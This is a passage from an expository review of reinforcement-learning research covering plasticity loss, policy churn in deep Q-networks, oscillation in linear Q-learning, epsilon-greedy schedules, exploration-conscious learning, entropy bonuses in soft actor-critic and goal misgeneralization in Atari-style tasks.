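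*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity (2026)* presents a theory of plasticity loss with two mechanisms. One is that gradients become too weak, for which it proposes a remedy. In the PPO agents that Grieco and colleagues studied, the gradients became too large instead. Each explanation may be right for different algorithms, in which case no single measurement would detect every loss of plasticity.

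In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained simulated robots with soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous actions, and added noise to the robots' sensors or actions. They measured plasticity throughout training by shifting the value network's own predictions by random amounts and checking how much of the resulting error the network could remove in a fixed number of updates.

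Plasticity fell most sharply early in training. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps improved results in the two harder tasks, and the advantage of resetting grew with sensor noise in all three tasks. But in the easiest task, agents with more plasticity did slightly worse, so a drop in plasticity doesn't always limit the reward.

In one hard task, running with a four-legged robot, the ordinary agents failed under strong sensor noise mainly because their value estimates grew out of control. Resets help because they discard the bad estimates. Plasticity injection would keep those estimates, so it might not end the plateau even though the network is the problem.

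### Too little data or too little learning?

The exploitation gap and plasticity injection are more informative together than separately. The gap shows whether the agent has produced better behaviour than its policy normally does. Injection tests whether a fresh head can learn more from the agent's experience. The table applies once researchers have removed the effects of luck and random actions from the gap.

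| Exploitation gap | Effect of injection | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Reward rises | The network had good experience but had lost the plasticity to learn from it |
| Large | None | Something else prevents learning, such as interference or runaway value estimates |
| Small | Reward rises | Lost plasticity kept the agent from improving enough to reach better experience |
| Small | None | The agent lacks better experience, or its policy is already near-optimal |

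A small gap can occur together with lost plasticity because the agent collects its own data. If the network can't learn the next small improvement, the agent never reaches the situations where it could discover a larger one, so poor learning can cause a lack of good data.

The two tests can't detect better behaviour that the agent has never tried. An agent that always scores the maximum of 500 in cart-pole has no gap and gains nothing from injection. The same is true of an agent that earns nothing in the five-move task because it has never found the rewarded sequence.

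Measuring the gap in Assault would help test the exploration explanation. If the agent never learned to shoot sideways because it rarely tried to at the right moment, even its best 5 percent of episodes should end not far above 2,800 points. If some of them scored well above that, the agent would already have experienced the new stage, and the question would be why it didn't learn from that experience.

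## Does a flat curve mean that the policy has stopped changing?

The exploitation gap and plasticity injection can help explain why an agent has stopped improving, but its policy may still be changing. In deep Q-networks, the greedy policy can keep changing rapidly while the reward stays the same. Some simpler learners instead settle permanently on the worst policy available to them.

### How fast does the greedy policy change?

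*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* compares the greedy policy before and after a single learning update. Policy churn is the share of states in which the greedy action changes. The paper measures it on states drawn from the agent's replay buffer, so a churn of 10 percent means that one update changed the greedy action in a tenth of those states.

"The Phenomenon of Policy Churn" (Schaul et al., 2022) reports that, on average across 15 Atari games, one update changed the greedy action in about 9 percent of states for Double DQN and about 6 percent for R2D2. The researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10 percent of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured number is about one. Double DQN makes roughly ten million updates in a full run, so its greedy action changes about a million times in the average state.

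Churn continues after the reward curve goes flat. Late in training on Pong, when the agent's performance no longer changed and was arguably optimal, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5 percent of states. At that rate, a state's greedy action changes once every 20 updates on average.

Much of this change seems to come from the same states switching back and forth between actions. R2D2's policies generally differed in 20 to 60 percent of states after 100 updates, not much more than after 20 updates. If each update had changed the action in a new random 6 percent of states, almost every state would have changed after 100 updates.

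A policy can also stop changing for reasons unrelated to its quality. In a preliminary test with an actor-critic agent, which learns both a policy and a value estimate, churn fell to zero because the researchers had lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of training.

### Which changes are harmless?

Changing the greedy action doesn't affect the reward if both actions are equally good. In many games, the player can't steer while falling, so it doesn't matter which direction the policy selects in mid-air. An agent that has to reach a spot up and to the left can often go up first or left first. The researchers call a set of policies that are equally good in every state a null space. A policy can keep changing within this set indefinitely without affecting the reward.

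One test of this used Catch, a small game in which a ball falls down the screen and the agent moves a paddle under it. While the ball is high, the agent often has time to spare, so several moves are equally good. Long after the agent had learned to play perfectly, most of the churn occurred in such states. Updates changed the action less and less often in states where the choice mattered.

Low churn isn't a sign of a good policy, either. In the game Freeway, the agent learned to play well in one of three training runs, and its score collapsed to zero in the other two. The failed runs had much less churn than the successful one.

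### Can churn replace random actions?

Double DQN updates its network after every four actions, so even a fully greedy agent follows many slightly different policies within one episode.

To find out how much this churn contributes to exploration, the researchers trained Double DQN in four ways, with epsilon set to either 0.01 or 0 and the agent acting with either the latest network or the target network. The target network changes only once every 7,500 updates, so acting with it removes most of the churn from the agent's behaviour.

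| Epsilon | Acting with the latest network | Acting with the target network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Normal performance | Sometimes worse |
| 0 | Often still good | Often collapses |

The agent often needed only one of the two sources of variety, but removing both often made its performance collapse. Each setting had only three seeds per game, but a complete collapse across many games is hard to explain by chance.

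The experiment doesn't show that churn can replace random actions from the start. All four versions kept the usual decay of epsilon during the first 2 percent of training, so even the agents whose epsilon fell to 0 began with a lot of random play. R2D2 had no such phase, and setting its epsilon to 0 seemed to hurt exploration in about half of the games. The missing random phase may be the reason, but R2D2 also makes far fewer updates, so it goes through fewer different policies.

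Double DQN's policy also churns far more than exploration requires. When the researchers gave the agent a separate network for acting and refreshed it about every 1,000 updates, the agent kept most of the exploration benefit of churn.

### What causes churn, and does reducing it help?

The researchers tested several possible causes:

- **Duplicate actions:** Churn would be unsurprising if the agent were only switching between buttons that do the same thing. But adding redundant actions had little effect, and most switches were between actions that weren't equivalent.
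- **Nearly equal values:** If two actions have estimates of 60.0 and 60.1, a tiny error can reverse their order. A learning method that widens such gaps reduced churn substantially.
- **Changing data and targets:** The researchers trained a copy of a good agent on data from a policy that no longer changed, and in another test also gave it fixed returns to predict. Churn stayed high in both.
- **Depth:** When they froze everything except the network's last layer, churn dropped sharply.

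They conclude that churn most likely requires both noisy updates and a network in which every update can affect all states. Such a network also makes interference possible.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, argue that churn can feed on itself. Training on one batch of data shifts the value estimates in other states, which can change the policy there. The changed estimates and policy then distort the next update. Their method, CHAIN, draws a second batch from the training data and adds a penalty to the loss:

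penalty = λ · average of (Q_now(s, a) − Q_before(s, a))²

Here Q_before is the network before its latest update, the average runs over the second batch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

CHAIN reduced churn and raised Double DQN's returns in MinAtar, most clearly in Asterix and Seaquest. A version for PPO penalised changes in the policy. With networks four times wider than usual, this version raised the average final return from 3,014 to 4,917 for a simulated four-legged robot and from 2,998 to 4,831 for a humanoid.

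This is consistent with the finding that churn helps exploration, since an agent can have much more churn than exploration requires. But a steadier policy may not be the reason for the gains, because the penalty restrains the whole network, and Tang and Berseth argue that it also helps preserve plasticity.

*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a case where changing the policy too early does lasting damage. In a small four-room grid, PPO adjusted its policy to its first, inaccurate value estimates. The new policy avoided the areas where the agent could have corrected those estimates, and around iteration 80 it forgot much of what it had learned. The paper's remedy is to collect data with a separate policy and hold the main one fixed until the value estimates settle.

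### An oscillation that looks like convergence

Theory can show more exactly how a policy can keep changing while the reward curve stays flat. Most of this theory deals with linear learners, which estimate each action's value as a weighted sum of fixed features.

Lim and Lee (2025), in *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation*, give an example with one state, two actions and a single weight, θ (theta). The estimates are

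Q(action 1) = 0.45 · θ
Q(action 2) = 0.79 · θ

Action 1 earns 0.5 points and action 2 loses 0.78, so the agent should always take action 1. But action 2 has the higher estimate whenever θ is positive. For action 1 to have the higher estimate, θ must be negative, which makes both estimates negative.

When θ is close to zero, future values hardly affect the updates, and each one moves θ in proportion to the feature times the reward. Action 1 pushes θ up by 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225, and action 2 pushes it down by 0.79 × 0.78 = 0.616, both multiplied by the learning rate. The two pushes balance if the agent takes action 1 about 73 percent of the time.

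Suppose epsilon is 0.2, so the agent takes the greedy action 90 percent of the time. When θ is slightly negative, the agent takes action 1 in 90 percent of steps, and θ rises. Once θ is positive, the agent takes action 2 in 90 percent of steps, and θ falls. θ settles at zero, but the greedy action keeps switching.

If epsilon is 0.6, the agent takes the greedy action only 70 percent of the time. With a negative θ, it takes action 1 less often than the 73 percent needed for balance, so θ keeps falling until it settles at about −1. The greedy policy is then stable and correct. The border between the two cases lies at an epsilon of about 0.53. (Lim and Lee define epsilon as the full probability of the non-greedy action, which halves this value. Their version also allows the agent to take the non-greedy action most of the time, and above 0.73 there are two solutions.)

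The table shows the long-run results, calculated for a small learning rate. The last column gives the reward the agent would earn at the same epsilon if action 1 were always the greedy action.

| Epsilon | How often action 1 is greedy | Average reward per step | Reward if action 1 were always greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 89% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
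| 0.2 | 79% | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 73% | 0.16 | 0.50 |

If epsilon decays slowly from 1 to 0, the reward climbs until epsilon reaches 0.53 and then stays at 0.16. The greedy policy is always right before this plateau, but during it the policy is wrong more and more often. The reward stays flat because the agent also takes fewer random actions, so it keeps taking action 1 about 73 percent of the time. The flat curve makes learning look finished, and so would a plot of the weight θ, which stays near zero.

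### Three endings from the same start

In this example, no value of θ gives correct estimates. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) show in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* that similar problems can occur even when the learner can represent the true values exactly.

Gopalan and Thoppe ran a variant of the deep Q-network three times on a task with two states and two actions in each. They used a replay buffer, a target network and an epsilon of 0.05, but replaced the neural network with a linear learner that has two weights. This learner can represent the best policy's values exactly, with the weights (1, 0). All three runs had the same starting weights, and the greedy policy for those weights was already the best one. One run ended at the optimum, another settled on a worse policy, and the third kept switching between two bad policies.

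The table gives the discounted reward of each greedy policy from state 1, calculated from the published rewards and transition probabilities.

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | How a run can end there | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Settles at the optimum | 2.58 |
| 2 | 2 | Settles at a worse policy | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1 | Switches to and from the policy below | −1.34 |
| 1 | 2 | Switches to and from the policy above | −2.38 |

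To explain these endings, Gopalan and Thoppe divide the plane of possible weight pairs into greedy regions. Within a region, the greedy action in each state stays the same. Here, two straight lines divide the plane into four wedge-shaped regions, one for each policy.

As long as the weights stay inside a region, the agent collects the same mix of data, and the average update follows a simple formula:

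average update = b − A · θ

Here θ stands for both weights, and b and A depend on the region. In this task, the updates pull the weights towards a point that Gopalan and Thoppe call the region's landmark. When the weights cross a border, the greedy action changes in one state. The agent had been taking the old greedy action 97.5 percent of the time in that state and now takes it 2.5 percent of the time, so the data and the average update change abruptly. The weights then start moving towards a different landmark.

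The learner can settle at a landmark that lies inside its own region. The best policy's landmark does, but so does the landmark of the policy that takes action 2 in both states. At the second landmark, the learner estimates the value of action 1 in state 2 as about −0.56, although its value under the best policy is 1.91. The error persists because the agent rarely takes that action, so the action has little influence on the updates.

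If the updates on both sides of a border point towards it, the weights can't leave. They slide along the border and settle where the two updates cancel out, while the greedy policy keeps switching. The third run ended this way. If the policy switches quickly enough, the average reward is flat as well.

An ordinary differential equation can't describe this, because it allows only one direction of movement at each point. Gopalan and Thoppe therefore use a differential inclusion, which allows a set of directions:

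dθ/dt ∈ h(θ)

Inside a region, h(θ) contains only the usual average update. On a border, it also contains every weighted average of the updates on either side. In the one-weight example with an epsilon of 0.2, the average update near θ = 0 is about −0.53 when θ is positive and 0.14 when it is negative. The weighted average is zero when the first has a weight of 21 percent and the second 79 percent. The 79 percent matches the table above.

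Gopalan and Thoppe prove that the differential inclusion captures all the long-run behaviours of an idealised version of the algorithm, which draws its data from the current policy's long-run behaviour instead of a replay buffer. The proof assumes that the learning rate shrinks suitably, the agent keeps visiting every state and the weights stay bounded.

The theory shows which outcomes are possible, but not how likely each one is. The early updates probably mattered a lot in this experiment. The learning rate was 2 divided by the number of updates so far, so a few unlucky samples at the beginning could move the weights far into another region, where the learner would be stuck once the steps became small.

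### Settling on the worst policy

Gopalan and Thoppe give another two-state task in which the updates lead to the same landmark from every region. The weights converge and the greedy policy stops changing, but the learner always ends with the worst of the four policies.

An example from Young and Sutton (2020), *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, illustrates the reason. The agent goes left or right at the start and then collects two rewards. The left path gives 1 and then −1, for a total of 0. The right path gives −1 and then 3, for a total of 2.

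The learner can't tell the first place on the left from the second place on the right, so the two share one estimate. The first place on the right and the second place on the left also share one.

If the agent goes left, it learns that 0 points remain from the first place and −1 from the second. Because the estimates are shared, the right path appears to be worth −1, so the agent keeps going left. If it goes right, it learns that 2 points remain from the first place and 3 from the second. The left path now appears to be worth 3, so the agent switches to the left path and keeps taking it.

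In both cases, the estimates are exactly right except on the path the agent doesn't take, but it needs the estimates for that path to choose between the two. Young and Sutton ran Q-learning on this task 30 times with an epsilon of 0.05. It moved towards the better path at first, then switched to the worse one and stayed there.

Swapping the two rewards on the left path, so that −1 comes before 1, makes the policy oscillate between the two paths. When the agent goes left, it estimates that the right path is worth 1 and the left path 0, so it switches to the right. There, its estimate for the left path becomes 3, so it switches back.

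More exploration doesn't always solve this kind of problem. In another one-state example by Lim and Lee, both actions lose points, and the features of actions 1 and 2 are 0.5 and 1. The weight becomes negative to match the losses, which makes action 1's estimated value higher even if action 2 loses less. If the probability of taking the non-greedy action is above 0.04, there is also a solution where action 2 has the higher estimated value. But Q-learning can't settle there, because the updates move the weight away from it.

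### Do these results apply to deep networks?

None of this can happen in tabular Q-learning under the classical convergence conditions, because correcting one value doesn't change the others. The updates still change abruptly when the greedy policy changes, but Gopalan and Thoppe prove that the average update always reduces the largest error in the table.

A large neural network is somewhere between a table and a learner with one or two weights. Young and Sutton tested small deep Q-networks on versions of their tasks in which every place had its own input. With four hidden units, the networks learned the better path in all three tasks, although very slowly in the worst-case task. With two hidden units, they usually settled on the worse path in that task, but 7 of the 30 runs oscillated instead.

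In a third task, however, where a linear learner can get stuck on either path, many of the two-unit networks first moved towards the worse path, but all eventually found the better one. Young and Sutton couldn't tell whether deep Q-networks generally recover in this way or whether the result was specific to their set-up.

Extra capacity probably makes these problems less common in Atari games. Young and Sutton note that the games take up only 2 to 4 kilobytes, while leading agents use networks with more than a million weights. They expect limited capacity to matter more as agents work in larger worlds. Even a large network may have similar problems, because training never fits its estimates perfectly.

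Policy churn is probably a different phenomenon from these oscillations. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* notes that oscillation occurs when a learner has too little capacity to represent the values, whereas larger networks usually churned more. Churn also dropped sharply when only the last layer was trainable, which suggests that the linear theory doesn't explain it. The high churn in Pong therefore isn't evidence that the agent was sliding along a border.

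Making the policy change smoothly with the estimates removes the jump but doesn't guarantee a good result. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites recent proofs that linear Q-learning remains stable with a suitably smoothed policy. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) shows that linear Q-learning may still fail to converge with such a policy. In Young and Sutton's tests, actor-critic agents with smooth policies settled on a mixture of left and right where Q-learning oscillated. In the worst-case task, they ended up on the worse path, as Q-learning did.

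The jump complicates the theory even for tabular Q-learning. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) has to exclude epsilon-greedy from its convergence rates for this reason, although the algorithm converged in the paper's test with an epsilon of 0.1.

During a plateau, researchers can save copies of the network at several points, compare their greedy actions on a fixed set of states, and test each copy with epsilon at zero. If the actions differ but the scores don't, the changes are harmless on that task. In the one-weight example, about three quarters of the copies would score 0.5 per step and the rest −0.78, although the training curve stays at 0.16. If neither the actions nor the scores differ, the policy has stopped changing, but it could still be the worst one, as in the task with two paths.

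## How does the exploration rate change which policy is learned?

A policy that has stopped changing still depends on the exploration schedule that produced it. Some algorithms learn a policy that accounts for the agent's random actions, so a different epsilon leads to a different policy. Epsilon also determines how far the training data extend beyond the greedy path, and so how much the agent can learn about recovering from mistakes.

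### Walking along a cliff

Cliff walking, an example from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the first effect. The agent crosses a grid 12 cells wide and 4 cells high. It starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping into the cliff gives a reward of −100 and puts the agent back at the start.

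The shortest path takes 13 steps: one up, eleven along the edge and one down. On eleven of these moves, including the first, one of the four actions leads over the cliff. With an epsilon of 0.1, the agent takes that action 2.5 percent of the time, so

chance of a fall = 1 − 0.975^11 ≈ 24%

A route one row further up takes 15 steps and has only about a 3 percent chance of a fall, most of which comes from the first move.

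The better route depends on epsilon. A fall from the edge costs about 107 points, including the steps the agent has to repeat. Along the ten cells beside the cliff, the expected loss is roughly

10 · (ε/4) · 107 ≈ 267ε

At an epsilon of 0.1, this is about 27 points, while the detour loses only 2. The two routes are equally good at an epsilon of about 0.0075. An agent that will always act with an epsilon of 0.01 should therefore take the detour, and one with an epsilon of 0.001 should walk along the edge.

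Q-learning finds the edge path at any of these values. Its updates use the best next action, so its estimates assume that the agent always takes that action, but the agent keeps falling during training. SARSA, a similar algorithm, replaces the maximum in the Q-learning update with Q(s′, a′), the value of the action a′ that the agent actually takes next.

When a random action takes the agent over the cliff, the penalty lowers SARSA's value estimates for the cells along the edge. SARSA therefore learns a safer route and earns more reward than Q-learning during training, although its greedy policy takes longer to reach the goal.

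As epsilon goes to zero, the Q-learning agent stays on the edge, and its reward rises because the agent stops falling off. The SARSA agent moves to the edge if epsilon decreases slowly enough that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. If epsilon decreases too fast, the SARSA agent may get stuck on the detour, just as the agent with the two slot machines got stuck on the worse one.

With a slow decay, both reward curves level off at −13, the best possible return. If the agents then went back to taking random actions at the old rate, they would fall in about a quarter of their attempts to cross.

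### Learning the best policy for a noisy agent

Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, turn the idea behind SARSA into an explicit goal. They look for the policy π that earns the most when the agent follows it with probability 1 − α and otherwise follows a fixed policy π₀:

best π = the policy that maximises expected discounted reward under (1 − α) · π + α · π₀

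If π₀ picks actions uniformly at random, α is simply epsilon (and has nothing to do with the learning rate).

Shani and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for an agent that sometimes acts at random is an ordinary reinforcement-learning task in a modified environment. In the modified version of cliff walking, an agent that chooses "right" usually moves right but sometimes moves in a random direction, as if the ground were slippery. The best policy for the slippery grid is also the best policy for the agent that sometimes acts at random in the original grid.

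They propose two ways to learn it. The "expected" version changes the Q-learning target, replacing the best next value with a weighted average:

(1 − α) · max Q(s′, a′) + α · average Q(s′, a′)

The "surrogate" version assigns each outcome to the action the agent selected, even if a random action replaced it. In a deep Q-network, a simple form of this only requires storing the selected action in the replay buffer instead of the one executed.

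Once an agent has exactly the best policy for its level of noise, taking fewer random actions cannot make it perform worse. Such a policy can't produce the loop described earlier, which the agent needed random actions to escape, because it would choose the escaping action itself. This guarantee doesn't extend to continuous actions with Gaussian noise.

The drawback is that the policy aims at a different task from the original one. The paper bounds the loss compared with perfect play:

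loss ≤ αL / (1 − γ) + 2(1 − α)γδ / (1 − γ)

L is the most an agent can expect to lose by acting randomly for one step and perfectly afterwards, and δ is the error in its value estimates. More noise increases the first term, but it shrinks the second because the agent relies on its estimates less often. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the first term is ten times L, which is a large loss when the agent is next to a cliff.

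The same paper shows this danger in a maze where the agent must get through a narrow passage beside a cliff to reach the goal. When the agent acts randomly 30 percent of the time, the best policy is to stay on the near side, collect tiny rewards and never try for the goal. Performance improved when the researchers used their knowledge of the maze to lower α to 0.1 around the passage.

They also tested the method on five Atari games in which one wrong action can end the episode. The agents trained with an epsilon of 0.01, and the table gives their scores at an epsilon of 0.001, with 90 percent confidence intervals.

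| Game | Double DQN | Surrogate version |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 402 ± 14 | 392 ± 5 |
| Fishing Derby | −37 ± 15 | −3 ± 19 |
| Frostbite | 1,720 ± 191 | 2,686 ± 278 |
| Qbert | 15,627 ± 497 | 16,082 ± 338 |
| Riverraid | 9,049 ± 443 | 12,846 ± 241 |

The gains are clear in Frostbite and Riverraid. The expected version made no clear difference in any of the five games. A surrogate version for continuous actions raised the average training reward in all six simulated robot tasks.

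Tolerance of random actions can't explain much of the Atari gains, because the agents were tested with almost no random actions. A more likely reason, which Shani and colleagues give for the cliff, is that an agent that falls less often gets further and collects more useful experience. The tests are also weak evidence of robustness, since an agent that copes when 1 percent of its actions are random may still fail at 10 percent.

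### What disappears from the training data

An epsilon-greedy agent reaches states off its usual path mainly through random actions, apart from the variety that policy churn adds. With four actions, the chance of five non-greedy choices in a row is (0.75ε)^5. This is about 24 percent when ε is 1, but 2.4 in a million at 0.1 and 2.4 in 100 billion at 0.01. In a run of 50 million steps, it would happen about 120 times at 0.1 and almost certainly never at 0.01.

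The replay buffer keeps the more varied experience from early training only for a while. If epsilon falls linearly from 1 to 0.1 over the first million steps, and the buffer holds the latest million steps, random actions make up 55 percent of the buffer when the decay ends. That share falls to 21 percent half a million steps later and to 10 percent after another half a million, when no data collected with epsilon above 0.1 remains. Training may continue for tens of millions of steps after that.

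*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) measured how much this variety helps. The agent had to find a goal in a small grid of four rooms connected by doorways. It trained on 40 starting situations for 500,000 steps, with a replay buffer large enough to keep every step. Epsilon fell from 1 to 0.01 over the first 50,000, 100,000, 200,000, 300,000 or 500,000 steps, depending on the run. By the end, random actions made up about 6 percent of the buffer with the fastest decay and about 50 percent with the slowest.

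The researchers tested the greedy policy with 100 seeds per schedule. Its return on the training situations was almost the same for all five schedules. But with slower decay, the policy was optimal in a larger share of the states that the agent could have reached during training, and it did better from new starting positions and even with doorways where the agent had never seen them.

In a longer run of a million steps, epsilon reached its floor halfway through, and performance in new situations began to fall once exploration had faded. The training return did not show this decline. When Weltevrede and colleagues changed the buffer sampling so that the agent drew rare combinations of state and action as often as common ones, performance in new situations kept improving. The agent had therefore been losing useful knowledge because varied experience made up a shrinking share of its training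 data.

### Does continued exploration help in new situations?

This effect also occurs without neural networks. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found it with a table of Q-values on a 5-by-5 grid. During training, the agent always started in one corner and had to reach a neighbouring corner, four steps along the edge. In the test, it started in a different corner, four steps from its usual path.

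One agent used epsilon-greedy exploration. Another added a bonus to the value of each action, which was larger for actions it had rarely tried in that state:

bonus = c · √(ln t / N(s, a))

Here t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) counts the agent's earlier tries of that action in that state, and c sets the size of the bonus. Both agents quickly reached the best possible training return. From the new corner, the agent with the bonus reliably found the best path. The epsilon-greedy agent did much worse, and its results varied widely between runs, even though the researchers had tried ten values of epsilon and kept the one with the best test results.

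Jiang and colleagues then built a deep version called EDE. It trains several value estimates at once and explores where they disagree. Parallel copies of the agent also explore to different degrees throughout training. On unseen levels of Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the deep Q-network variant it builds on. Dabney and colleagues' method of repeating a random action for several steps helped QR-DQN only slightly. Some of EDE's advantage may come from learning the training levels better, so the Procgen scores are weaker evidence than the results from the small grid, where both agents had mastered the training task.

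Exploration can also help in states that the agent could never have reached in training, though the reason is less obvious. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a cross-shaped grid. The agent starts at the end of one of the four arms and has to move to the centre, and each starting position has its own background colour. If the agent trains only on the best paths, it can choose its direction from the colour alone. An agent that wanders between the arms before solving the task sees every colour combined with every direction, so it has to learn to use its position instead.

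In the Explore-Go paper, a PPO agent solved all four training tasks perfectly but failed when the background had a new colour. It succeeded when trained with Explore-Go, which begins each training episode with a random number of purely exploratory steps. The agent then tries to solve the task from wherever it ends up, and learns only from that attempt.

But more exploration isn't always better. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, added random steps to the replay buffer of a deep Q-network agent in the four-room grid. The agent did slightly better in new layouts, but its value estimates became less accurate on average. The value of a random step depends on how well the agent would do from the state where the step ends, and the agent has little data for estimating this if it has rarely followed its own policy from there.

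Explore-Go avoids much of this problem because the agent then solves the task from each unusual state. With 200 training layouts and 20 seeds, it clearly beat the ordinary agent on new layouts. A third agent, which kept exploring throughout training, tried more state-action combinations than Explore-Go, but its estimates were less accurate and it did worse on new layouts. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't fully separate the effects of coverage and accuracy. Most of their tasks involve reaching a place, so it is uncertain how far the benefit extends to other kinds of task.

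These results suggest that stopping epsilon's decay at a higher floor is a crude remedy. It keeps unusual states in the data, but the agent also keeps making random mistakes after reaching them.

### An agent that forgot where mistakes matter

The exploration schedule may also affect whether the agent keeps track of which states are dangerous. *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tracks this over the course of training. It defines the criticality of a state as the variance of its Q-values across the available actions. If four actions have Q-values of 9, 8, −1 and −1, the variance is about 23, and a wrong choice would greatly reduce the expected return. If the values are 9, 8, 8 and 8, the variance is about 0.2, and the choice hardly matters.

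The first task was a maze with a narrow gap between two cliffs, where a step up or down was always fatal. Five deep Q-network agents trained with ordinary exponential decay and five with an adaptive schedule, which lowered epsilon only when the average reward beat its previous best and raised it otherwise. Both groups earned similar rewards, which levelled off after about 1,200 of 2,000 episodes. With exponential decay, the gap stood out as critical at first but less so later, whereas it remained critical with the adaptive schedule.

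The pattern was similar in a motorway-driving simulation. The researchers built four traffic situations in which a wrong move would cause a crash. With exponential decay, criticality fell in all four after about episode 1,000, even though the reward kept improving. With the adaptive schedule, criticality held up in three of them.

Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that the adaptive agents remembered the danger because they had more varied experience, but their maze data don't fit this explanation well. Both groups visited the gap about equally often, but the agents that forgot had tried the fatal actions there more often. The adaptive schedule also lowered epsilon faster per episode, although its episodes were longer. The difference between schedules may be real, but its cause is unclear.

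It is also unclear how much the loss matters. The agents that forgot still earned as much as the others, so they still chose suitable actions most of the time. Policy churn is more likely when action values are close together, but the study didn't test whether these agents switched to fatal actions more often. The authors also note that high variance can reflect uncertainty instead of danger. With only five agents per schedule, the study is best read as a warning that an agent's estimates for dangerous states can get worse while reward stays the same.

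### When rewarding randomness backfires

Some algorithms reward exploration directly. Soft actor-critic maximises the reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. This often makes agents more robust, because they learn to prefer situations where many different actions work.

The same preference can be harmful in tasks that require precision. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which an agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. The agent then picks a second number. In the good state, it earns 1 point if this number is between −0.1 and 0.1 and loses 20 otherwise. In the bad state, it always loses 1 point.

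The best policy is clearly to go to the good state and choose a number near zero. But the entropy of a uniform choice is the natural logarithm of the width of its range. In the good state, the agent can safely spread its choices over a range of only 0.2, while in the bad state it can use the full range of 2. If the bonus has a weight of 1, the two states are worth roughly

good state: 1 + ln 0.2 ≈ −0.6
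bad state: −1 + ln 2 ≈ −0.3

The bad state therefore looks better. Soft actor-critic learned to go there, while PPO learned the right policy. More training wouldn't have helped soft actor-critic, because it had correctly solved the task it was given, which included the bonus.

Unlike an entropy bonus, the exploration-conscious approach of Shani and colleagues accounts for the damage that random actions do without rewarding the agent for taking them. Their agent avoids a narrow passage only if random actions make it too dangerous. An agent with an entropy bonus may avoid the passage even if it could get through perfectly, because precise actions earn a smaller bonus.

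Zhang and colleagues also prove that adding suitable intermediate states to any task can make the entropy-maximising policy as bad as the worst possible policy in the original task, without changing which policy is truly best. The proof doesn't show how often such traps occur in practice.

In realistic control tasks with five seeds each, soft actor-critic did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. Soft actor-critic quickly learned the quadrotor task with a simplified physics model but always failed with a realistic one. In one state where the vehicle was about to leave its path, value estimates that included the entropy bonus were higher for steering further away, while estimates trained on the same data without the bonus were higher for steering back.

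An entropy bonus helped in other tasks. Soft actor-critic did better than PPO at balancing a two-part robot arm, getting around a wall and making a one-legged robot hop. In the wall task, the bonus kept the agent from converging on a poor policy that never got past the wall.

To check that the bonus caused the failures, the researchers simultaneously trained one set of estimates with it and one without. When the two sets differed strongly, the agent used the set trained without the bonus. This mostly corrected its behaviour in the vehicle and quadrotor tasks. The comparison is impractical with many action dimensions. Still, its results, like those from lowering α around the narrow passage in the maze, support the idea that agents should act less randomly in the few states that require precision.

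## Why can a high, stable reward hide a policy that fails when the task changes?

Training reward depends only on what a policy does in the states the agent visits. Policies that act the same way in all of these states have the same reward curve, however much they differ elsewhere. Exploration determines how much of the training environment the agent sees, but after training the agent may also face situations that this environment never contained. The reward curve doesn't show how the policy will act in them.

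If an agent has four actions and never visits ten of the states during training, 4^10 greedy policies, or about a million, differ only in those states and earn exactly the same training reward. The agent's network, its learning algorithm and chance determine which one it learns.

Reward also only weakly constrains a policy in situations that are rare during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves this for tasks made up of many levels, such as differently shaped mazes. The paper compares the true goal with a proxy goal that calls for the same behaviour in most training levels but not all.

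Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the proxy conflicts with the intended goal in 1 percent of training levels. A policy that always pursues the proxy then earns at most 0.01 less than the best policy on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return can therefore end with this policy. If the goals later conflict in 90 percent of levels, and each conflict lowers the policy's return by at least 0.8, it will earn at least 0.72 less than the best policy on average.

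The theorem proves only that training can end this way, but experiments have found several kinds of failure.

### Playing from memory

Most researchers who use Atari games run them in the Arcade Learning Environment. In the environment's original form, nearly every game is deterministic and always starts the same way, so a program can score well by finding a good sequence of button presses and repeating it.

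*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this with a program called the Brute. It stores the histories of actions and screens it has encountered in a tree, follows the best one so far and occasionally tries a random action. Nothing it learns in one history carries over to another.

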